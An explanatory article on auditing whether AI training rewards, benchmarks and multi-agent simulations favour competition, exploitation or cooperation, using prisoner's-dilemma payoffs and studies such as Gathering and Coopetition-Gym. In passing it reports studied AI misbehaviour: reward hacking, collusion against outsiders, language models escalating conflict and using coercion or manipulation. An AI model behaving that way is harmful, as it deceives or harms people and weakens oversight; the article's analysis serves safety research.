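# How to tell whether AI training objectives, benchmarks and simulations reward competition, exploitation or cooperation

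## What it means for a task or test to reward competition, exploitation or cooperation

A task rewards a kind of behaviour when an agent scores higher by behaving that way than by doing anything else it could do. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train systems by rewarding some of what they do, and later choose between systems by comparing test scores. Whatever the designers of a fishing game intend, training and selection both favour restraint if the top score goes to the agent that leaves enough fish to breed, and taking as much as possible if it goes to the agent that lands the most fish in a day.

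An agent is anything that takes in its situation and chooses actions, such as a program that plays chess. Its objective is what somebody has trained or told it to maximise. A reward is a number that the training process gives the agent for what it did, like points in a video game. Training repeatedly adjusts the agent to make rewarded actions more likely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A simulation is an artificial environment in which agents act over many steps, for training or testing.

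Reinforcement learning is the standard form of training by reward. As *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 3 ten steps ahead is worth about 1.05 now. An agent with a low γ therefore has little reason to treat a partner well if the resulting goodwill would bring rewards only much later.

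### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) opens with two bank robbers in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only get token sentences on firearms charges. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. With points in place of prison terms, so that more is better, the game looks like this:

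| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's. A payoff is what a participant receives for a given combination of choices. The numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 are conventional, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod used them in his tournament between computer programs. Any four numbers ranked in the same order would also produce the dilemma.

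A player's best response is the choice that gives them the most, taking the other player's choice as fixed. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is Row's best response either way, and because the table is symmetric, it is also Column's.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Nor is the case where one cooperates and the other defects, because the cooperator could go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0, and it is the only one. It gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each player 3.

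### Competition, exploitation and cooperation as payoffs

Competition means trying to do better than others when one side's gain tends to be another's loss. In purely competitive games, called zero-sum games, such as chess or poker, the gains and losses cancel exactly. Du and colleagues classify environments with several agents by their rewards. An environment is competitive if the rewards sum to zero, cooperative if all agents share one reward, and mixed-motive if each agent has its own reward and their interests partly agree and partly conflict.

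The prisoner's dilemma can become any of these, depending on how a trainer turns its payoffs into rewards. If each agent's reward is its own payoff, the game is mixed-motive. It is also a social dilemma, because individually attractive choices leave everyone worse off than mutual cooperation would. If the trainer instead rewards each agent with its own payoff minus the other's, an agent gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, −5 for cooperating against a defector, and 0 when both make the same choice. Mutual cooperation then earns the same as mutual defection, so the reward no longer reflects the gains from working together. If both agents receive the sum of the two payoffs, each gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does, and 2 when neither does. Cooperating is then the best response whatever the other does.

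In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that in the vast majority of real strategic interactions, the parties' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. Tests built on pure competition are therefore a narrow sample of the situations agents will meet.

Cooperation means acting so that the participants do better together than if each pursued only its own payoff. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes it as agents finding ways to improve their joint welfare. In the table, mutual cooperation yields 6 points in total and mutual defection yields 2. The total alone is a poor sign of cooperation, though, because when one player defects against a cooperator the total is 5, nearly as high as the best outcome, and the defector gets all of it.

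That lopsided outcome is exploitation, which means gaining by leaving another party worse off than a stated baseline. Column gets 0, but would have got 3 if both had cooperated and 1 if both had defected, so it is worse off by either baseline. Often the result depends on the baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a seller who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than with no sale, because the water saves her life, but worse off than with a fair sale. In another of its examples, an employer gains $10 an hour from a worker who needs $2 to subsist, and pays her $3. The job creates a surplus of $8, of which the employer keeps $7. The worker is $1 better off than with no job but $3 worse off than with an equal split of the surplus, which would mean a wage of $6.

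Philosophers disagree about which baseline is right. Equal division of the surplus does not account for every case, and older writers used the market price instead. John Locke, for example, thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. Somebody auditing a game or simulation doesn't have to settle this disagreement, but needs to state what the other party would otherwise have had. A bargaining agent that leaves its partner slightly better off than no deal will look harmless if the baseline is no deal, but predatory if the baseline is an equal split.

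Most of these philosophers use "exploitation" for a wrong, although nobody blames a chess player for exploiting a weak defence. Exploitation measured in payoffs implies neither blame nor intention, but it still requires that the exploiter benefits. An agent that burns a neighbour's crop and gets nothing by it has done harm without exploiting anyone, though it would earn points for the burning under the reward that subtracts the other's payoff. AI researchers also speak of a system exploiting a flaw in its grader. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, and it need not involve another party.

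Cooperation can harm people outside the group that cooperates. The robbers cooperate by staying silent, which serves them both, but the table leaves out the bank. If the bank loses 5 points when they stay silent and nothing when they confess, the total for all three parties is 1 when the robbers cooperate and 2 when they defect. Social welfare, the sum of payoffs, therefore means little unless we know whose payoffs are included. Dafoe and colleagues warn that agents can use their skill at cooperating to exclude others, and that some of the abilities needed for cooperation are close to those needed for coercion. Markets work because firms compete, and several methods for keeping AI systems safe depend on one system not siding with another. This is why Hammond and colleagues list collusion, which is cooperation among some agents that harms those outside the group, alongside failures to cooperate.

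### What a task pays for, what agents learn, and what they already had

Three questions need different evidence: what an environment rewards, what agents trained in it learn, and what a model brings to a test from earlier training. If an agent exploits its partner in a test, that alone does not show that the test rewards exploitation or that the agent learnt it there.

An environment's payoffs and rules determine whether it rewards competition, exploitation or cooperation, and in a small game an analyst can work this out by hand. The rewards alone do not predict how players will behave. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not defect throughout. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, answered that a long repeated game differs from a single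 round, and that people cannot be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves.

Agents can fail to learn the behaviour a reward favours, so finding out what they do learn requires training runs. Du and colleagues explain that when a team shares a single reward, it is unclear whose action earned it, so an agent that did nothing useful gets the same encouragement as the one that did the work. Each agent that improves also changes the environment for the others. Mixed-motive games also have many poor equilibria in which a group of learners can settle.

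Hammond and colleagues argue that training can select for dispositions, which are lasting tendencies in how an agent treats others, largely independent of its current goal. They describe two layers of selection. The training process adjusts a single system, and then developers, customers and regulators decide which systems to keep, copy or drop. If either layer rewards systems for outperforming others, or makes them compete for a limited resource, it might favour vengefulness, aggression or deceit, as evolution plausibly did in humans.

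In early 2025 that was mostly an argument by analogy. Hammond and colleagues call it plausible, but describe as largely unanswered whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. They say the same about whether such effects survive further training or tasks unlike those the agents trained on. They also note that existing tests of language models in groups did not usually try to trace behaviour back to training data or methods. One of the few exceptions they cite found that repeated play combined with self-critique made language models more aggressive in a simple negotiation game.

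The tendencies a model brings to a task are easiest to see when it hasn't been trained on that task. In an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), which Hammond and colleagues summarise, language models ran eight simulated nations. All five models were used off the shelf, with no training in the simulation, and all five showed some escalation, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. This tendency may come from human writing, which is full of grudges and the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. But a capable model may also work out during the simulation that an aggressive move would be to its advantage, so this result does not prove a standing disposition to escalate.

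Vallinder and Hughes (2024) put populations of three language models through the same repeated social dilemma over several generations, with later agents able to inherit successful strategies. Hammond and colleagues report that Claude populations cooperated around 80 to 90 per cent of the time, GPT-4 populations began near 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini populations often fell below 60 per cent. Because the rules were the same for all three, the rules alone cannot explain the gap. However, the later figures reflect both the models' initial tendencies and the effects of selection over the generations.

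AI models can fail to cooperate because of their earlier training, even when none of them gains from the failure. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. When the two models drove on the same road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models had the same goal of letting the vehicle through. A low cooperation score may therefore reflect conflicting conventions rather than selfishness.

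A test can also shape how models behave without being used to train them. Once developers keep the models that score well on it and discard the rest, it is part of the selection process.

### Where an incentive can enter

The obvious way to tell what a task rewards is to look at its payoffs. If the 5 in the table were 2, a player facing a cooperator would do best to cooperate too, although mutual defection would still be an equilibrium.

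The other agents in the environment, or co-players, can reverse the incentive even if the payoffs stay the same. Over ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates, constant defection earns 50 points and constant cooperation earns 30. Against a partner that cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move, constant defection earns only 14, while constant cooperation still earns 30. Defecting only in the last round would earn 32, so a learner that meets only partners of this kind still has some incentive to defect, but it has good reason to cooperate in nearly every round.

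The scoring rule turns what happened into a number or a rank, and ranking players by who beat whom can make a game zero-sum even when its payoffs are not. With language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score the first one's answers, so training also rewards whatever the human raters liked about a hard bargain. Telling a model to "beat the other player" sets a different objective from telling it to "earn as much as you can" in the same game. Even a role alone may affect behavior. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Campedelli and colleagues (2024) in which assigning roles to language models, with no instruction on how to act, led to coercion and manipulation.

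Enforcement can also change which action a task rewards. If each defection incurs a 3-point fine, defecting against a cooperator earns 2, less than the 3 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector earns −2, less than the 0 for cooperating. Cooperation is then the best response in both cases. Removing the fine restores the original payoffs, so cooperation under a fine is weak evidence about what the same agent would do without one.

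## Calculating what a payoff table rewards

The 3-point fine made cooperation the best response in the prisoner's dilemma, but any fine above 2 points would have been enough, since defecting never gains a player more than 2. Calculations like this need only the payoff table, so a designer can do them before training any agents. Game theorists and computer scientists have devised several, some of which show why a player would defect, while others measure how much the group loses from defection or how much the players would have to care about one another before they cooperated.

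### Greed and fear

Game theorists write T for the "temptation" payoff of defecting against a cooperator, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, and S for the "sucker" payoff of cooperating alone. In the table these are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache (2002) defined a two-player social dilemma by inequalities among the four. Mutual cooperation must yield more than mutual defection (R > P), cooperating alone (R > S), and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). A player must also have a reason to defect, which exists if T > R or P > S. The table meets every condition, but the turn-taking one only narrowly (6 > 5). If T were 7, two players who took turns would each average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

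The two reasons to defect are called greed (T > R) and fear (P > S), though the players need not feel either. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* measures them as the differences between these payoffs, so in the table greed is 2 and fear is 1.

The prisoner's dilemma combines greed and fear, but *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) describes two other games that each have only one of these motives. Chicken has only greed, because a player wants to defect against a cooperator but give way to a defector, since mutual defection is the worst outcome. Stag Hunt has only fear. In the paper's version, the payoffs are 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, so a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect.

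The remedy depends on whether fear, greed or both motivate defection. Adding slightly more than 1 point to a lone cooperator's payoff would make cooperation the best choice in this Stag Hunt, whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change would remove the fear but leave the greed, turning the game into Chicken.

These inequalities sort games into dilemmas and non-dilemmas, but a table with T at 3.01 satisfies them just as one with T at 5 does. To measure how serious a dilemma is, we need to use the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

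### The common interest and the conflict

Any two-player game is the sum of a common-interest game, in which both players receive the same payoff, and a conflict game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. To find the two parts, Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, write Row's payoff as A and Column's as B. The common-interest part gives each player (A + B)/2. The conflict part gives Row (A − B)/2 and Column (B − A)/2. Adding the parts restores the original payoffs, and *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014), which reviews the method, notes that the split is unique.

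| Row, Column | Payoffs | Common interest, each | Conflict: Row, Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

In the common-interest part alone, cooperation is best. Switching to defection lowers Row's payoff by 0.5 if Column cooperates and by 1.5 if Column defects. In the conflict part, the same switch raises Row's payoff by 2.5 in both cases. The net gain is therefore 2 if Column cooperates and 1 if Column defects, which are the greed and fear values found above.

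In a two-player game, a player's own payoff equals half the sum of the two payoffs plus half the difference between that player's payoff and the other's. A trainer could reward the sum or the difference instead of each player's own payoff. An agent rewarded with its own payoff already gives equal weight to the joint result and to coming out ahead.

Kalai and Kalai developed the split to settle disputes between players who can pay each other. In their Sacrifice game, Row can decline, which leaves both players with $0, or sacrifice, which costs Row $1 and gives Column $3. The common-interest part is worth $1 to each player if Row sacrifices. In the conflict part, Row would lose $2 by sacrificing, so Row would decline, leaving both with $0. The proposed settlement adds the best result of the common-interest part to the result of the conflict part when both players play their best. That comes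 to $1 each, so Row sacrifices and Column pays Row $2. An auditor could use this settlement as a baseline for measuring exploitation. If an agent playing Column persuaded Row to sacrifice without payment, Row would end up $2 below the baseline.

A large conflict part is not itself evidence of exploitation. Suppose Row can take a prize worth 5 or leave it, and Column gets nothing either way. If Row takes the prize, the payoffs are 5 and 0, the same as when Row betrays a cooperator. They split into the same two parts, but Column has lost nothing. To detect exploitation, we have to compare cells. When Row switches from cooperating to defecting, Row gains 2 and Column loses 3 if Column cooperates, and Row gains 1 and Column loses 4 if Column defects.

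### What selfish play costs the group

The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the price of anarchy. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines it as the highest possible social welfare, meaning the players' total payoff, divided by the social welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. For the table, that is 6/2 = 3, so the players could get three times the total payoff they get in equilibrium.

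The related price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so both ratios are 3. In the Stag Hunt above, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, with totals of 8 and 2, so the price of anarchy is 4 and the price of stability is 1. Cooperation can sustain itself in the Stag Hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, yet the price of anarchy alone makes the Stag Hunt look like the worse dilemma.

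Neither ratio measures how much a player gains by defecting. If the payoff for mutual defection rises from 1 to 2, the price of anarchy falls from 3 to 1.5, but a player facing a cooperator still gains 2 by defecting. Someone using the price of anarchy to compare these games as training tasks might wrongly conclude that the second gives agents less reason to defect, when the only change is that mutual defection harms the group less.

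### How much the players would have to care

Apt and Schäfer's own measure is based on the temptation to defect. They add *a* times social welfare (the sum of the players' payoffs) to each player's payoff, and define the selfishness level as the smallest *a* at which a best joint outcome becomes a Nash equilibrium. In the table, a player facing a cooperator then receives 3 + 6*a* for cooperating and 5 + 5*a* for defecting. Mutual cooperation is stable once 3 + 6*a* is at least 5 + 5*a*, so the selfishness level is 2.

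We get the same number by dividing the defector's gain by the group's loss. The defector gains 2 and the total drops by 1, from 6 to 5, so the result is 2. A high selfishness level therefore means that the gain from defecting is large relative to the harm to the group. Because social welfare includes a player's own payoff, a player with an *a* of 2 values each of their own points at 3 and each of the other player's at 2.

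Some games have an infinite selfishness level. Apt and Schäfer find this for the tragedy of the commons, in which each player chooses how much of a shared resource to use. At the best joint outcome, a player who uses slightly more gains much more than the total payoff falls, and the ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the excess shrinks. A large weight on social welfare can still bring the players close to the best outcome.

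Apt and Schäfer's bonus has to come from somewhere. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, redistribute the existing payoffs instead. Each player promises in advance to pass a fixed share *s* of its reward to the other. Against a cooperator, cooperating then earns 3(1 − *s*) + 3*s* = 3, while defecting earns 5(1 − *s*). Cooperating is at least as good once *s* reaches 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating earns 5*s* and defecting earns 1, so a share of 0.2 is enough. At *s* = 0.4 cooperation is therefore a dominant choice, meaning one that is at least as good as the alternative whatever the other player does. Above 0.4 it is strictly better. (Willis and colleagues report the share each player keeps, which here would be 0.6.)

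If each player passed half of its reward to the other, both would receive identical rewards and the game would become purely cooperative. This table requires each player to pass on only 40%. Separate owners would need a common currency and a binding agreement to make such transfers, while a trainer who controls both agents' rewards can mix them directly.

The two thresholds agree here, since a player who keeps 0.6 of its own reward and receives 0.4 of the other's values the two payoffs at 3 to 2, the same proportions as before. They disagree on Stag Hunt. A game's selfishness level is 0 if it already has at least one good equilibrium, and Stag Hunt does. Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be dominant, so in the same Stag Hunt each player must pass on a third of its reward, because a player who expects defection would otherwise defect. The stricter test seems better for auditing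 agents that will meet partners they have never trained with, since it doesn't rely on both sides expecting the same equilibrium.

### Changing the payoffs but not the incentives

A measure of incentives should give the same result for any two payoff tables that create the same incentives. Adding 10 to every payoff is an easy test, because it doesn't change how much a player gains or loses by switching choices. The next table applies this test to the prisoner's dilemma, along with a less obvious change that gives a player 4 extra points whenever the *other* player defects. It also includes Stag Hunt for comparison.

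| | Prisoner's dilemma | 10 added to every payoff | 4 added when the other defects | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, R, P, S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 15, 13, 11, 10 | 5, 3, 5, 4 | 3, 4, 1, 0 |
| Greed, fear | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Conflict part when one player defects alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Price of anarchy | 3 | 1.18 | 1 | 4 |
| Selfishness level | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Share to pass on | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.33 |

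Adding 10 to every payoff lowers the price of anarchy from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.18. Subtracting 0.9 from every payoff instead raises it to 21. The price of anarchy is therefore meaningful only when the zero point isn't arbitrary, as when payoffs count fish or money. Apt and Schäfer prove that adding a constant never changes the selfishness level, and Willis and colleagues show the same for their threshold. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number leaves all three measures unchanged.

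A player's own choice doesn't affect whether it receives the extra 4 points, so defecting still gains it 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. But mutual defection now pays 5 each, which makes it the best outcome for both players. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) calls two games strategically equivalent when they differ only by payoffs that a player receives regardless of its own choice. The original dilemma and the altered game are equivalent in this sense, even though defecting hurts the other player in the original and helps them in the altered game.

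*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) criticises the split into common interest and conflict because it mixes payoffs that affect a player's decision with payoffs that do not. In the altered game, the common-interest part favours defection and the conflict part has shrunk from 2.5 to 0.5, although no player's incentives have changed. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that when three or more firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, their game is strategically equivalent both to one in which all the firms receive the same payoff and to one in which their payoffs sum to zero.

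An auditor therefore has to compare an agent's own payoffs to see what the task rewards it for doing, and check the other players' payoffs to see whether that behaviour helps or harms them. An agent that compares only its own payoffs would learn to defect in both versions of the dilemma, but this would be harmful only in the first.

Adding the same amount to every payoff leaves all incentives intact but can still change what agents learn. In the learning model of Macy and Flache, which Izquierdo and colleagues analyse, a player becomes more likely to repeat an action that paid more than a fixed aspiration level, and less likely to repeat one that paid less. With an aspiration level of 2, mutual cooperation is the only outcome in the original table that satisfies both players, so it is the only one they can lock into. If every payoff rises by 10 and the aspiration level stays at 2, they can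 lock into any of the four outcomes, including mutual defection.

### More than two players

Payoff tables become unwieldy as players are added. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) drew two lines on a graph instead. The horizontal axis of a Schelling diagram shows how many other players cooperate. One line shows what a cooperator earns at each point, and the other shows what a defector earns.

Suppose five players have 10 points each, and each player either contributes all 10 to a common fund or keeps them. The organiser multiplies the fund by 2.5 and divides it equally among the five. Each contribution therefore gives every player 5 points, including the contributor.

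| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a contributor | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Payoff to a player who keeps the points | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

On a graph, these payoffs form two parallel lines, with the defectors' line 5 points above the cooperators', so each player always does better by keeping the points. The gap at the left end, where nobody else contributes, represents the fear of contributing alone. The gap at the right end represents the greed of keeping the points while the other four contribute. The dilemma is that players get 10 each if they all keep their points (the left end of the upper line) but 25 each if they all contribute (the right end of the lower line).

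The price of anarchy is 125/50 = 2.5. Apt and Schäfer's formula for the selfishness level of such a game, with *n* players and a multiplier *m*, is (1 − *m*/*n*)/(*m* − 1), which gives 1/3. By the reward-transfer method, each player would have to pass on half its reward, divided equally among the other four. With ten players and the same multiplier, the selfishness level rises to 1/2 and the share each player would have to pass on rises to three-quarters, because each contributor gets back only 2.5 of its 10 points. The price of anarchy stays at 2.5. Apt and Schäfer note that experimental economists have observed that people, too, are more tempted to free-ride in larger groups and less tempted when the multiplier is higher.

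The lines need not be parallel. Suppose the same five players are contributing to a bridge that is worth 15 points to each of them and needs three contributions, and extra contributions are not refunded. A player does better by contributing if exactly two others do, and by keeping the points otherwise, so the lines cross twice. No player gains by switching when nobody contributes or when exactly three players do. With three contributors, each of them gets 15 points and the two free-riders get 25 each, for a total of 95. If all five contributed, the total would be 75.

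Researchers disagree about whether a game like this is a social dilemma. Willis and colleagues point out that Schelling's definition allows some players to defect in the best outcome, but their own does not, because it requires every additional cooperator to raise the total payoff. This affects how a benchmark should be scored, since one that gave points for the number of contributors would rank the wasteful group of five above the efficient group of three.

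A Schelling diagram also assumes that it doesn't matter *which* other players cooperate. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player ring in which defecting earns a player 1 point and cooperating gives 3 points to the next player along. If one of the other two cooperates, a player might receive 3 points from it or nothing, depending on its position in the ring, and a single line can't show both outcomes. Who depends on whom also affects how much of their reward players must pass on to make cooperation dominant. Each must pass on 0.4 if all players divide their contributions equally between the other two, but only 0.25 if each gives its contribution to the player whose help it relies on.

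Cooperation can also be partial. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a public-goods game in which the first part of each contribution earns a higher multiplier than the rest. With five players and multipliers of 3 and 2, players who keep less than 60% of their reward would contribute until the multiplier drops. They would contribute everything only if they kept less than 40%. An analyst who models the choice as all or nothing would miss the intermediate outcome.

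### Repeated games and people outside the table

All these calculations treat the game as if the players met once. According to the 2023 paper by Willis and colleagues, playing a fixed number of rounds does not change the reward-transfer threshold, because players who reason backwards from the last round will treat each round as a single game. Nash doubted that people could carry this kind of reasoning through a hundred moves.

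Repetition matters more if the game has no known end. Suppose two players each cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. With a discount factor γ, continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting now is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good once γ reaches 0.5, and at 0.9 it is worth 30 against 14. Whether the same payoffs can sustain cooperation therefore depends on γ, a training setting that is not in the table. Even a high γ does not guarantee cooperation, because constant defection by both players is an equilibrium at any γ.

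The table also leaves out everyone who is not playing. The price of anarchy and the selfishness level count only the two robbers' payoffs, so by both measures, the best joint outcome is for them to stay silent. Silence is no longer the best outcome once the bank's loss is added to the sum, even though the bank makes no choices. A designer who left out that loss and set the rewards so that silence became the dominant strategy would be rewarding collusion.

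In most simulations, nobody has written down the payoffs. *Coopetition-Gym v1* by Pant and Yu (2026) is a recent exception. Its twenty environments mix cooperation with competition and define their payoffs with explicit formulas. A separate setting determines whether each agent's training reward is private, cooperative or a mixture, so an analyst can change the reward without changing the underlying game. When cooperation consists of thousands of small actions with no payoff formula, the analyst has to estimate the payoffs from agents trained in the simulation.

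## Finding what a simulation rewards by training agents in it

A simulation with thousands of steps can still yield a payoff table if the analyst treats whole policies as the choices. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its action in each situation. A player who follows a peaceful policy for an entire run then counts as cooperating, and one who follows an aggressive policy counts as defecting. The audit has five steps:

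1. Choose something measurable that separates the kinds of policy, such as attacks per minute, and set thresholds.
2. Write policies of each kind by hand, or train agents under conditions that produce them.
3. Pair the policies in every combination and run the simulation many times with each pair.
4. Average what each player earned, and enter the averages in a table.
5. Analyse the table in the same way as one that a designer wrote down.

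Suppose two agents collect apples and can knock each other out for a while. The averages, in apples per run, might look like this:

| | Column peaceful | Column aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Row peaceful | 300, 300 | 90, 420 |
| Row aggressive | 420, 90 | 200, 200 |

Greed is 120 apples and fear is 110, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player would have to pass on about 36% of its reward to the other to make peace the dominant choice. Aggression against a peaceful player is also exploitation, since the victim drops from 300 apples to 90. To separate selfishness from exploitation, an auditor can add a third policy that picks apples as fast as possible but never attacks. With more players, the auditor can plot the averages on a Schelling diagram.

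These payoffs are estimates, unlike payoffs written down by a designer. If each average had a standard error of 80 apples, the standard error of the greed figure would be about 113, nearly as large as the figure. The analyst could not then rule out a Stag Hunt, in which only fear gives players a reason to attack.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

The method for social dilemmas comes from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind (2017). They define a sequential social dilemma as a simulation with a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies whose average returns satisfy Macy and Flache's inequalities. Cooperation is usually a matter of degree, so they set two thresholds and exclude policies that fall between them from both sets.

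In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, two agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps and earn 1 point per apple. A collected apple reappears after a fixed delay. Each agent can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hitting the other agent earns no points, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself. They varied how quickly the apples came back and how long a hit agent stayed out, and measured aggression by how often agents fired while both were in play.

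After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less often where apples were plentiful or removal was brief. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. If the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

To build the payoff tables, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies from the settings with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive policies from the opposite settings. They then paired these policies in each version of the game. Most of the versions that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time. A player therefore does better when both are aggressive than when it is the only peaceful one. However,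 an agent trained with plentiful apples may be bad at finding scarce ones, so some of the peaceful policies' lower payoffs could come from inexperience rather than peacefulness.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and every wolf close enough when it is caught gets a reward. Cooperation, meaning joint capture, became more common when the bonus for it was larger and when wolves could share it from further away. Some wolves learned to meet first and then hunt, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Depending on the settings, the payoff tables were those of a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

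Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents without changing the games. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that larger networks helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game, since aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Agents can therefore learn different behaviour in two simulations with the same kind of payoff table, because the table leaves out how hard each policy is to learn.

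A higher discount factor made agents defect more in both of these games, although it favours cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, firing the beam takes time now and brings extra apples only later, so agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more. The exception was when apples came back too fast for one agent to collect them all, because even these agents then had no reason to attack.

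### Searching for policies that nobody supplied

A table of two policies can't show that a third would earn more than either. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) turned the method into a loop. The analyst fills in a table for the existing policies and works out how players would mix them. A learning algorithm then trains a new policy to earn as much as possible against that mix. The analyst adds a row and column for the new policy and repeats the process. If an aggressive new policy earns more than every peaceful policy in the table, the analyst has found an incentive that the original policies didn't reveal.

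The same paper found that agents trained together can overfit to each other and earn less reward with partners from a separate training run. Melting Pot, a later benchmark, tests agents with unfamiliar partners.

An audit also applies only to the exact rules it used. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) tests its algorithms on a game also called Gathering, in which apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby. Picking too many therefore reduces everyone's future harvest, even if nobody attacks. Overpicking did not have this effect in the 2017 version, because an apple came back after the same delay no matter how many others the agents had taken.

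### When harming a partner pays

Coopetition-Gym, by Pant and Yu, can calculate rewards from the same payoffs in three ways. The private reward is the agent's own payoff. The cooperative reward is the average payoff of all agents. The integrated reward for agent *i* is πᵢ + Σ Dᵢⱼπⱼ, which is its own payoff plus each partner's payoff multiplied by a weight Dᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. Some environments add terms for trust, loyalty or reciprocity.

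The weights represent how much one party depends on another. Pant and Yu estimated them from historical records for a simulation of the joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD panels. Sony relied heavily on Samsung's factories, so its weight on Samsung's payoff is 0.86, while Samsung's weight on Sony's payoff is 0.64.

Under the integrated reward, harming a partner pays whenever the private gain exceeds the partner's loss multiplied by the weight. Leaving aside the extra terms, we can work out how much an agent must gain before it pays to cost its partner 10 points:

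| Reward | Gain above which a partner's loss of 10 pays |
|---|---|
| Private | 0 |
| Integrated, Samsung | 6.4 |
| Integrated, Sony | 8.6 |
| Cooperative | 10 |

If Samsung could gain 7 points by making Sony lose 10, its reward would rise by 0.6, although the two firms together would lose 3. Sony's reward would fall by 1.6 if it did the same to Samsung. Even the cooperative reward doesn't rule out exploitation, because an agent that gains 11 points by making its partner lose 10 raises the average, and so its own reward, by half a point.

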